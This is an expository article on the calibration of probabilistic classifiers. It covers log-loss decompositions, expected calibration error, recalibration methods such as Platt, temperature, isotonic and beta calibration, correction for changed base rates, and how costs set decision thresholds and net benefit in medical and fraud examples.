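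Grouping loss can also lead to wrong decisions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) derives the minimum harm from using the calibrated probability to make decisions, given the spread of true risks at one output. In the example, the true risks have an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04. With that average and variance, some harm is certain only if the decision threshold is between about 0.24 and 0.43. Harm is not certain at a threshold of 0.2, because a group in which 80% of people had a risk of 0.2 and 20% had a risk of 0.7 would have the same average and variance, and treating everyone in it would be acceptable. In the actual example, however, treating everyone at that threshold means treating 500 people whose risk is only 0.1.

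Dividing people into smaller groups can reduce a model's grouping loss, but it leaves fewer training cases for estimating each probability. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes this trade-off for decision trees. In its squared-error example, a tree that puts every case in one group has no calibration error and a grouping loss of 0.15, for a total loss of 0.5. Another configuration has a grouping loss of 0.12, but its calibration error is 0.29 and its total loss is 0.75.

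The irreducible part of log-loss depends on the information available. Suppose a new blood test divides the people with a risk of 0.5 into two equal groups with risks of 0.2 and 0.8. The irreducible part falls from 0.509 to 0.413. If the model has access to the test result but still gives everyone a probability of 0.15, its log-loss remains 0.683 and its grouping loss rises from 0.102 to 0.198. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore define each component relative to a level of information. Under log-loss, the grouping loss is the information about the outcome that is in the input data but not in the model's output.

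### Calibration error as the loss that the best remapping removes

The definition of calibration error compares predictions with observed frequencies. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that it is also the amount by which the best possible remapping of the outputs would lower the loss. In symbols, for a model f and any function g applied to its outputs,

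calibration error = loss of f − lowest loss of g(f) over all g

and the lowest loss is the refinement error.

If a remapping g changes a group's output from p to g(p), the group's average log-loss becomes D(c‖g(p)) + H(c), where c is the group's observed frequency. H(c) does not change, and D(c‖g(p)) is zero when g(p) = c, so the best remapping replaces every output with the frequency observed at that output. In the example, it replaces 0.15 with 0.3 and lowers the group's average log-loss by 0.072.

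Remapping a classifier's outputs doesn't change its refinement error as long as different outputs stay different. For example, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would damage its calibration but not its refinement. Merging two outputs can increase the refinement error but can't reduce it, because the classifier no longer separates the cases that received one output from those that received the other.

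Matching the average prediction to the base rate is a weaker correction than recalibrating. In an example from Kull and Flach, a model predicts 0.9 for four cases, three of them positive, and 0.3 for four others, two of them positive. Its average prediction is 0.6, while the base rate is 0.625. Multiplying the odds of every prediction by about 1.18 corrects the average but lowers the log-loss only from 0.717 to 0.715. Recalibrating the predictions to the observed frequencies of 0.75 and 0.5 lowers it to 0.628. Adding 0.025 to every prediction also corrects the average but raises the log-loss to 0.732, because the prediction of 0.9 was already too high. Kull and Flach prove that correcting the average by multiplying the odds never raises log-loss if the base rate is known exactly.

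In practice, the observed frequency at each output is an estimate, and the split is meaningless when a dataset is so small that each output occurs only once or twice. Among the ten payments used earlier, no fraud shares a predicted probability with a genuine payment, so the formula assigns the whole log-loss of 0.314 to calibration error and none to refinement error. The "best remapping" would turn 0.90 and 0.35 into 1, and 0.45 and 0.40 into 0, which only reproduces the outcomes in this dataset.

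Berta and colleagues' result offers a way round this problem. An analyst can fit a simple remapping, measure the log-loss before and after it, and take the difference as an estimate of the calibration error. Ferrer and Ramos had already proposed this measure, preferably with the remapping fitted on separate data, and *V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error in the same way. However, Ferrer and Ramos point out that a small difference may mean either that the model is well calibrated or that the analyst chose an unsuitable remapping.

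### Separate minima during training

Neural networks train in passes over the data, called epochs, and developers usually keep the version from the epoch with the lowest log-loss on a validation set. Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error while training an image classifier. The two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and neither was at its minimum at the epoch with the lowest log-loss.

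One explanation is that flexible models become overconfident once they fit their training cases well, which raises the calibration error on new cases. Meanwhile, the network may still be learning to distinguish the classes, which lowers the refinement error. If the calibration error rises by more than the refinement error falls, the validation log-loss goes up and the developer stops training too early.

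Their procedure leaves calibration until the end:

1. After each epoch, fit temperature scaling on the validation set. For a binary outcome, this remapping multiplies every log-odds value by the same constant.
2. Calculate the validation log-loss after the remapping, as an estimate of the refinement error.
3. Keep the epoch with the lowest value and apply its remapping to the final model.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on SVHN, which contains images of digits from house numbers. They trained two networks ten times on each dataset, for 300 epochs per run, and kept 10% of the training data for validation. The table gives average results on test data. Both methods of choosing the epoch apply temperature scaling to the final model, so the differences come from the choice of epoch.

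| Network and dataset | Log-loss, epoch chosen by log-loss | Log-loss, epoch chosen by refinement | Accuracy, chosen by log-loss | Accuracy, chosen by refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
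| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The clearest gains were on CIFAR-100, where log-loss fell by about 3% with both networks and accuracy hardly changed. There was almost no difference on SVHN. Choosing the epoch by the Brier score worked about as well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but not on CIFAR-100.

Medical and fraud data usually come as tables, and on tabular data the benefit of choosing by refinement error depended on the size of the dataset. Berta and colleagues tested boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 such datasets. Choosing by refinement error lowered log-loss on most datasets with at least 10,000 cases, which left about 1,600 for validation. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the researchers warn that their estimate of refinement error can overfit a small validation set.

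The separation also appears in logistic regression. Berta and colleagues analysed data in which the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution. The direction of the model's weights determines how well it separates the classes, and their size determines how extreme its probabilities are. Refinement error depends only on the direction, whereas calibration error is zero only if the size matches how well the model separates the classes. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, affects both direction and size, and the penalty that gives the best direction generally does not give the right size. Rescaling the weights afterwards corrects the size without changing the direction.

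In one of the researchers' theoretical examples, choosing the penalty by refinement and then rescaling lowered the log-loss by 2%. The reduction reached 25% when the minima of calibration error and refinement error were far apart. Calibration error usually reached its minimum at a stronger penalty than refinement error when most inputs were equally informative. The order was usually reversed when only a few inputs were informative, which the researchers suggest may be typical of genomics.

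### Averaging models can worsen calibration

Developers often average the probabilities of several models to lower the log-loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which this harms calibration. Two models each predict either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations are equally common:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
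| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each model is perfectly calibrated. When Model 1 predicts 0.25, for example, the observed frequency is 0 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the other half, or 0.25 overall. The average is not calibrated, because none of the cases at 0.25 are positive and all of those at 0.75 are. Its log-loss is nevertheless lower:

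| | Log-loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Average of the two | 0.490 | 0.144 | 0.347 |

The average distinguishes three groups instead of two, which lowers the refinement error by 0.216. But its highest and lowest predictions are too close to 0.5. If two models with different information both predict 0.75, their agreement is evidence for a probability above 0.75, but their average is still 0.75. This raises the calibration error by 0.144, so the log-loss falls by only 0.072. Recalibrating the average to 0, 0.5 and 1 would lower the log-loss by another 0.144.

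Averaging also worsened calibration in their simulation, where two models that each used one variable were nearly calibrated and the average was much less so. It did not do so in their test on German credit data. Over 100 random splits, the average of a logistic regression and a random forest had a mean log-loss of 0.496, compared with 0.565 and 0.501 for the separate models. Its estimated calibration error was 0.028, compared with 0.033 and 0.040. One difference is that the models in the example were perfectly calibrated, so averaging could not improve their calibration.

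The credit data also show that a fitted remapping may be much worse than the best one. After recalibration on separate data, the averaged model's mean log-loss rose from 0.496 to 0.601, and the log-loss of both individual models also rose. The theorem about the best remapping applies when the true frequencies are known, but a remapping estimated from limited data can add more error than it removes.

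### Equal log-loss from different components

A fall in log-loss does not reveal which component fell. Consider again the two equal groups with risks of 0.1 and 0.5, and two possible replacements for the model that gives everyone 0.15:

| | Prediction for the 0.1 group | Prediction for the 0.5 group | Log-loss | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
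| Original model | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.683 | 0.072 | 0.102 | 0.509 |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.509 |
| Model B | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.612 | 0.103 | 0 | 0.509 |

Both replacements lower the log-loss by about 0.07. Model A is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the groups. Model B distinguishes them perfectly, but its calibration is worse than the original model's, and someone who reads its probabilities literally would underestimate the risk of both groups by more than half. Recalibration would lower Model B's log-loss to 0.509, the minimum possible with this information, but would not lower Model A's.

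Bröcker notes that a proper score doesn't always rank an uncalibrated forecast above or below a less informative one, since either weakness can outweigh the other. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that the total score should decide which model to use and that calibration error is only a tool for improving it. That is reasonable if nobody can change the models, but if recalibration is possible, the total can be misleading. It ranks Model A slightly ahead of Model B, although recalibration could improve Model B far more.

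Recalibration also reduces only the calibration error. Reducing grouping loss requires a model that makes better use of its inputs, and reducing irreducible uncertainty requires new information, such as another medical test. The drop in log-loss after recalibration, measured on the same held-out cases, estimates the calibration error. Separating grouping loss from irreducible uncertainty is harder because it requires the true risks, which are known only in simulations. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a more powerful model's predictions in place of the true risks. Comparing two models with the same inputs does not require the true risks, because the irreducible uncertainty is the same for both and cancels out. If both models are well calibrated, the difference in their log-loss is the difference in their grouping loss.

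## How calibration is measured and corrected

Recalibration can lower log-loss only if a model's predictions are miscalibrated, and predictions can be wrong on average, too extreme, or wrong only in part of their range. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the base rate | Observed-to-expected ratio, calibration intercept |
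| Weak | The predictions are also neither too extreme nor too cautious on average | Calibration slope |
| Moderate | At every predicted probability, the observed frequency equals the prediction | Reliability diagram |
| Strong | The prediction is right for every combination of inputs | No complete measure; reliability diagrams for subgroups help |

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of positive cases divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. The ten payments used earlier include two frauds, and their probabilities add up to 2.9, so the ratio is 0.69 and the predictions are too high on average. The calibration intercept measures the same error in log-odds. It is the constant that must be added to every prediction's log-odds to make the probabilities add up to the number of positive cases. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23 and an intercept of 0.81, so its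 predictions were too low on average.

A model can pass this test and still be useless. If everyone has a risk of 10% and a model gives half of them 1% and the other half 19%, the average is right. The calibration slope reveals the problem. To calculate it, an analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the prediction:

log-odds of the outcome = α + β × log-odds of the prediction

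The slope, β, is below 1 when predictions are too extreme and above 1 when they are too cautious. In this example the slope is 0 because risk does not rise with the prediction. With a slope of 0.6 and α = 0, a prediction of 95% corresponds to an actual risk of 85%, and a prediction of 5% to one of 15%. Van Calster and colleagues treat the slope as an indication of overfitting. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval that included 1.

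The slope and intercept describe a straight line, so they can miss curved patterns of error. Suppose three equally large groups have predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%, and observed frequencies of 15%, 40% and 95%. The observed-to-expected ratio is exactly 1, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, yet all three predictions are wrong. Ruling this out requires moderate calibration, which this article has so far called simply calibration. Strong calibration would also remove the grouping loss described in the previous section, but Van Calster and colleagues consider it unachievable in practice.

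### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram, called a calibration plot in medical papers, shows predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. The simplest version groups cases with similar predictions and plots one point per group. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points above it indicate predictions that are too low. If predictions are too extreme, the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

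The groups can have equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, or equal numbers of cases. Equal widths work badly for rare outcomes, because nearly all the cases fall into the first group. The horizontal position of the points also matters. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, gives an example with two groups. A model predicts 0 for four cases, one of them positive, and 1 for four others, three of them positive. Plotting the points at the centres of the groups, 0.25 and 0.75, puts both on the diagonal, even though the predictions are badly wrong. Plotting them at the average predictions, 0 and 1, shows the error.

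A smooth curve fitted to the individual cases avoids sorting them into fixed groups, although its shape depends on the smoothing method. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this curve, with confidence intervals. They advise against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks whether grouped data lie on the diagonal, because it does not show the direction or size of an error. The test can also miss a serious error in a small study and flag a trivial one as statistically significant in a very large study.

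### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |observed frequency in group m − average prediction in group m|

where nₘ is the number of cases in group m and N is the total. For the ten payments, five groups of equal width give:

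| Predicted probability | Payments | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | E to J | 0.133 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| Above 0.2 to 0.4 | C, D | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Above 0.4 to 0.6 | B | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| Above 0.6 to 0.8 | none | – | – | – | – |
| Above 0.8 to 1 | A | 0.900 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.16. Other groupings of the same ten predictions give different values:

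| Grouping | ECE |
|---|---|
| One group | 0.09 |
| Two groups of equal width | 0.11 |
| Five groups of two payments each | 0.14 |
| Five groups of equal width | 0.16 |
| Each payment separately | 0.24 |

Merging groups can lower ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but can never raise it. In an extreme case, a model predicts 5% for 100 people, of whom 15 fall ill, and 15% for another 100, of whom 5 fall ill. If both sets fall into one group, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 10%, so the ECE is zero even though the model predicts a lower risk for the set with more illness.

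Using more groups reduces cancellation but adds noise. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 20% for every case in a group of 20, the observed frequency will differ from 20% by about 7 percentage points on average, by chance. The average difference falls to 2.3 points with 200 cases and 0.7 points with 2,000. Because ECE takes absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling, which makes the estimate too high in small samples. Ferrer and Ramos demonstrated this with 400 simulated cases, where ECE indicated a small calibration problem in perfectly calibrated predictions.

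The ECE of 0.16 for the ten payments may therefore reflect chance. Spiegelhalter's Z statistic checks this by comparing the Brier score with the value expected if the predictions were calibrated, and expresses the difference in standard deviations. For the ten payments, Z is −0.86, well within the range that chance would produce.

ECE also measures absolute gaps, which are small for rare events. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and a model gives every payment a 0.01% probability of fraud, it underestimates the risk tenfold but has an ECE of only 0.0009. Ferrer and Ramos found a similar problem in a speaker recognition dataset in which 2% of cases were positive. The ECE was only 0.086 before recalibration, which removed 99.6% of the log-loss.

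A model that predicts the base rate for everyone has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 classifiers in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, and a model of this kind had the best average rank on a variant of ECE. With more than two classes, ECE usually covers only the probability of the most likely class, so it can miss errors in the probabilities of all the others.

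### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Recalibration requires cases that the model did not train on. Ferrer and Ramos explain that most modern models' predictions already look well calibrated on their own training data, so a correction fitted to those predictions would not suit new cases. If data are scarce, a developer can use cross-validation to get predictions for cases the model has not seen. The developer splits the data into three parts, trains a model on two and fits the correction on the third, then repeats this until each part has been held out once and averages the three corrected predictions.

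John Platt developed Platt scaling for support vector machines, which output scores instead of probabilities. For a model that already outputs probabilities, it works as follows:

1. Convert each held-out prediction to log-odds z.
2. Fit a logistic regression of the outcome on z, which gives the slope a and intercept b with the lowest log-loss.
3. Replace each new prediction with 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

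Platt scaling uses the same regression that gives the calibration slope, so it corrects only errors in the average and the spread. In the example with predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%, it would change nothing, because the slope is already 1 and the intercept 0.

Platt scaling assumes that the outcome's log-odds rise linearly with the score. This holds if the scores of positive and negative cases follow normal distributions with the same variance. *Calibration Meets Reality* (Sinaga and Nair, 2025) proves that the fitted slope and intercept approach the true values as data accumulate, but the proof assumes this linear relationship. Converting a model's probabilities to log-odds before fitting is also important. In simulations in *Classifier Calibration*, Platt scaling applied directly to probabilities corrected an underconfident model but did little for an overconfident one.

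Temperature scaling only divides every log-odds value by a constant T, the temperature, without adding an intercept. A temperature of 1.67 turns 95% into 85% and 5% into 15%, but leaves 50% unchanged. This works for predictions that are too far from 50% or too close to it. It cannot correct a model whose predictions are all too high, as usually happens when the base rate falls. Temperature scaling never moves a prediction across 50%, but it can move one across a lower decision threshold. For example, the change from 5% to 15% crosses a threshold of 10%.

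With several classes, temperature scaling raises each class's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The most likely class for each case stays the same, but the ranking of cases by their probability of a given class can change. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 in one case and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 in another. A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities of class 1 to 0.52 and 0.67, which reverses the order of the two cases.

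### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. It requires only that the observed frequency never falls as the prediction rises. The standard procedure is called pooling adjacent violators:

1. Sort the held-out cases by predicted probability and assign each its outcome, 0 or 1. Cases with equal predictions share their average outcome.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average, weighted by the number of cases.
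3. Repeat until no value is higher than the next.

From the lowest prediction to the highest, the ten payments have the outcomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The fraud D comes just before the genuine payment C, so the procedure pools them at 0.5. That is still higher than the 0 of payment B, so it pools all three at 1/3:

| Payments | Original predictions | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
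| E to J | 0 to 0.20 | 0 |
| D, C, B | 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.33 each |
| A | 0.90 | 1 |

*Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) describes the procedure as a form of grouping with boundaries that depend on how well the classifier ranks the cases. The result has the lowest Brier score of any remapping that never reverses the order of two predictions. Ferrer and Ramos point out that it is also the best such remapping for every other proper score. On these ten payments, it lowers log-loss from 0.314 to 0.191.

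Part of that improvement is overfitting. The remapping would change a prediction of 0.20 for a new payment to 0, and the log-loss would be infinite if that payment turned out to be fraudulent. *Classifier Calibration* therefore recommends clipping the results. Isotonic regression also creates ties, since B, C and D now have the same probability. The ties raise the AUC here from 0.875 to 0.938, because D had ranked below two genuine payments, but on new data they can remove real differences in risk.

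Venn–Abers prediction reduces the problem of isotonic regression assigning probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. It fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the case were negative and once as if it were positive, then combines the two results, p₀ and p₁, into p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). For a new payment with an uncalibrated prediction of 0.20, p₀ is 0 and p₁ is 0.25, so the combined probability is 0.20, whereas a single isotonic fit would give 0.

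### Beta calibration

Beta calibration is more flexible than Platt scaling but still uses a fixed formula:

log-odds of the new prediction = a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c

Beta calibration assumes that the predictions for each class follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The parameter a mainly affects predictions near 0, and b those near 1. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a prediction of 5% hardly changes, but one of 95% falls to 81%. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that the formula includes Platt scaling as the case a = b, and temperature scaling as the case a = b with c = 0. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the predictions don't change, so the method can leave a calibrated model unchanged, as *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) points out.

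Unlike Platt scaling, beta calibration can correct the example with three groups. Setting a = 0.08, b = 2.05 and c = −1.78 turns predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% into 15%, 40% and 95%, which lowers log-loss by 0.016. The perfect fit is expected, because the method has three parameters and the example has only three different predictions. With a continuous range of predictions, beta calibration would leave some error wherever the true curve has a different shape.

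*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) applies the method to naive Bayes, a classifier that treats inputs as independent within each class. When the inputs are dependent within a class, the model counts overlapping evidence more than once and becomes overconfident.

### Data requirements and ranking

| Method | Fitted quantities | Held-out data needed | Effect on ranking |
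|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Least | Unchanged |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Little | Unchanged if the slope is positive |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Somewhat more | Unchanged if a and b are positive |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Most | Creates ties but never reverses an order |

The table describes binary outcomes. No single minimum sample size applies to every dataset, but for rare outcomes the number of positive cases matters more than the total number of cases. If a correction only shifts the log-odds by a constant, the standard error of that constant is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of positive cases. With 100 positive cases, the corrected odds are usually within about 20% of the right value. With 25, they can easily be wrong by almost 50%.

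Isotonic regression needs more data because it estimates each level separately. If it divides 100 positive cases evenly among ten levels, each estimate depends on only ten, and the odds at a given level can be wrong by a factor of almost 1.9. In simulations in *Classifier Calibration*, isotonic regression fitted on 10,000 cases still left errors where the model had made few predictions. For measuring calibration rather than correcting it, Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer class.

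### Correcting for a changed base rate

A change in the base rate has a simple correction that does not require refitting. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are

odds = [b / (1 − b)] × [probability of the inputs in positive cases / probability of the inputs in negative cases]

where b is the base rate. If the base rate changes from b to b′ and the second factor stays the same, dividing the new odds by the old ones gives

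new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Correcting for a new base rate multiplies every prediction's odds by the same factor, which adds a constant to the log-odds and preserves the ranking. Suppose a developer trained a model in a hospital where 10% of patients had a disease, and a clinic wants to use it on patients of whom 2% have the disease. The factor is the new base-rate odds divided by the old, or (2/98) / (10/90) = 0.184. A prediction of 40% has odds of 0.667, which become 0.122, or a probability of 10.9%. The same formula can undo the effect of undersampling on a fraud model. With several classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

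For the correction to be valid, the original predictions must be calibrated for the original population, the new base rate must be known, and the inputs must have the same distribution as before within each class. The last condition means that the clinic's patients with the disease must resemble the hospital's, and likewise for patients without it. It fails if the clinic sees milder cases, which are harder to distinguish from healthy people.

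Correcting predictions for a new base rate also fails if the base rate changed because the population has a different mix of risk factors. Suppose young people have a risk of 5% and old people 20%. The base rate is 12.5% in a town with equal numbers of both, and 17% in a town where 80% of people are old. A model that predicts 5% and 20% is right in both towns. Applying the correction in the second town would raise these predictions to 7% and 26%, and their average to 22.5%, when the actual rate is 17%. A small sample of outcomes from the new population can reveal this mistake, because the calibration intercept should be near 0 after a valid correction.

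### A comparison of recalibration methods

Manokhin and Grønhaug recalibrated 21 classifiers with five methods: Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration, Venn–Abers prediction and Pearsonify, a recent method that derives probabilities from intervals. They used five-fold cross-validation on 30 binary datasets from TabArena, a collection of real tabular data, and set aside some of the training cases to fit the correction. They did not tune the classifiers' settings.

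| Method | Average change in log-loss | Share of tests in which log-loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers prediction | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

On average, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% but raised log-loss slightly, while Pearsonify raised log-loss considerably. The two scores may disagree on isotonic regression because it tends to produce probabilities of 0 and 1, which the Brier score penalises far less than log-loss does when they are wrong. Venn–Abers prediction also uses isotonic regression but avoids most of these extremes, and it produced fewer very large increases in log-loss than the other methods.

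The effect of recalibration varied widely between classifiers. Platt scaling lowered log-loss by almost 10% on average but helped in only half of the tests, so large gains in some tests must have outweighed losses in others. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical classifier, but worsened the log-loss of CatBoost, which uses boosted decision trees. Three of the four classifiers that were best before recalibration ranked higher on log-loss without it than with any of the five methods: CatBoost, TabICL (a pretrained neural network) and the Explainable Boosting Machine. The fourth, TabPFN, ranked higher with beta calibration.

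These losses may be due, at least partly, to smaller training sets rather than to the corrections themselves. The recalibrated models trained on fewer cases because the researchers had set some aside. Training the uncorrected models on the same reduced data would have separated the two effects. For a developer with a fixed amount of data, however, the combined effect is what matters, and it means that using all the data for training may be better when the model is strong. A developer can check this by comparing the log-loss of both versions on separate test data.

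Recalibration had almost no effect on accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. The largest average gain was 0.008%. AUC also changed by less than one percentage point on average for every method.

### Should calibration measures be used to judge a model?

Ferrer and Ramos recommend judging models by a proper score and using calibration measures only in development. Their main reason is that calibration measures ignore discrimination, so researchers have to report a second measure, often accuracy. If one model has better calibration and the other better accuracy, it's unclear which is preferable. A proper score ranks the models on a single scale that reflects the loss from decisions based on their probabilities.

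Ferrer and Ramos give an example from image classification. One network had a normalised cross-entropy of 0.092, about a fifth of which recalibration could remove. Another had 0.101 even after recalibration. A rule that accepted only well-calibrated models would choose the second network, although the first gave better probabilities. They add that if nobody can change the model, measuring its calibration serves no practical purpose.

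Van Calster and colleagues wrote guidance on evaluating medical models for STRATOS, an international initiative of statisticians that advises on the analysis of observational studies. They list a calibration plot among the essential results to report, along with AUC, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. They argue that log-loss and the Brier score are often less informative than separate assessments of calibration and discrimination. A calibration plot shows where the predictions are too high or too low, and therefore whether doctors who rely on them would treat too many patients or too few. Miscalibration may also be a sign that researchers do not fully understand the hospital or population where they are testing the model.

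Both groups favour proper scores for comparing models, and neither accepts ECE as a sufficient measure of a model's quality. They differ mainly because they have different users in mind. Ferrer and Ramos focus on people choosing between models, who can usually recalibrate them. The STRATOS guidance focuses more on hospitals that receive a finished model, and on the doctors and patients who read its probabilities.

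Ferrer and Ramos's approach does not show those readers whether the probabilities are too high or too low. If everyone has a risk of 10%, a model that predicts 5% and one that predicts 17% both have an excess log-loss of about 0.02. With a treatment threshold of 7%, doctors following the first model would treat no one, and those following the second would treat everyone. Ferrer and Ramos recommend scoring the specific decision when its costs are known, which would separate these two models, but a hospital would still need to know the direction of the error to correct it. Their claim that calibration has no practical role in a model that nobody can change is too strong, because a doctor who knows that such a model underestimates risk can still take that into account.

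The STRATOS approach uses calibration plots, which cannot rank two models, and sets no limit for acceptable error. An error of three percentage points could change many decisions if most patients have predictions near the treatment threshold, and almost none if their predictions are far from it. The STRATOS approach leaves the decision about whether an error is acceptable to measures of clinical utility, which depend on the harm of treating a healthy patient relative to the benefit of treating a sick one.

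## How costs set the decision threshold and log-loss averages over thresholds

A decision threshold follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let C(FP) be the cost of a false positive, such as advanced surgery for a benign tumour, and C(FN) the cost of a false negative, such as conservative surgery for a malignant one. Each is the extra harm of the wrong decision over the right one for the same patient, so correct decisions cost nothing. If a patient has a probability p of cancer, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(FP), and not acting has an expected cost of p × C(FN). Acting is cheaper when

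p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Threshold | Acceptable false positives per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 19 |

Doctors may find the last column easier to discuss than a probability. A surgeon who chooses advanced surgery at a 10% risk of malignancy accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report thresholds from 5% to 40% for this decision, based on discussions with clinicians from different countries. At 40%, a surgeon accepts up to three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

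The rule is defined for the patient's actual risk, so using a prediction instead assumes that the prediction is calibrated. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) therefore applies the rule to models with calibrated outputs. Errors change the decision only when they put patients on the wrong side of the threshold. If a model predicts 60% for patients of whom 90% have the disease, a threshold of 10% still leads to the right decision. But if it predicts 12% for 1,000 patients of whom only 60 have the disease, following the rule means treating them all. With a cost of 1 per false positive and 9 per missed case, the 940 false positives cost 940, while treating none of the patients would cost 540. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that calibration in a band around the threshold may therefore be enough.

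### Expected cost and net benefit

Expected cost is the average cost of a rule's errors per case:

expected cost = (C(FP) × FP + C(FN) × FN) / N

At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX had 164 false positives and 20 false negatives. If a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 9, the expected cost is (164 + 180) / 894 = 0.385. Van Calster and colleagues found the lowest expected cost, 0.35, at a threshold of 6%. This fits the model's tendency to underestimate risk, since some women with predictions below 10% had actual risks above 10%. Lowering the threshold partly corrected for this, as recalibration would have.

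Net benefit measures the same trade-off in true positives. It is the share of true positives minus the share of false positives, the latter weighted by the odds of the threshold t:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, the net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.443. Performing advanced surgery on all the women would have a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9 = 0.428, and performing it on none would have a net benefit of 0. The model's advantage over operating on everyone is 0.014, equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 100 women with no more unnecessary surgery. A rough 95% confidence interval for this advantage, based on these counts, is 0.004 to 0.025.

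If the two costs add up to 1, a false positive costs t and a false negative costs 1 − t. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that in these units

net benefit = base rate − expected cost / (1 − t)

On the same data and at the same threshold, the two measures therefore always rank models in the same order.

### Reading a decision curve

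A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside two reference lines. The line for acting on no one is 0 everywhere. The line for acting on everyone starts at the base rate and falls as the threshold rises, reaching zero where the threshold equals the base rate. A reader finds the threshold that matches the costs and compares net benefits there. Choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit would be a mistake, because the costs determine the threshold. ADNEX's curve was above both reference lines at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

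*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces the comparison of a model with each of these policies to one observed frequency. At a threshold t, the model beats treating no one if the share of positives among cases above the threshold is greater than t, and it beats treating everyone if the share among cases below the threshold is less than t. At a threshold of 10%, 72% of the women above the threshold on the ADNEX model had cancer, as did 6.3% of those below it, so the model passed both tests. Because these shares are averages, a model can pass both tests and still lead to the wrong decision for some groups.

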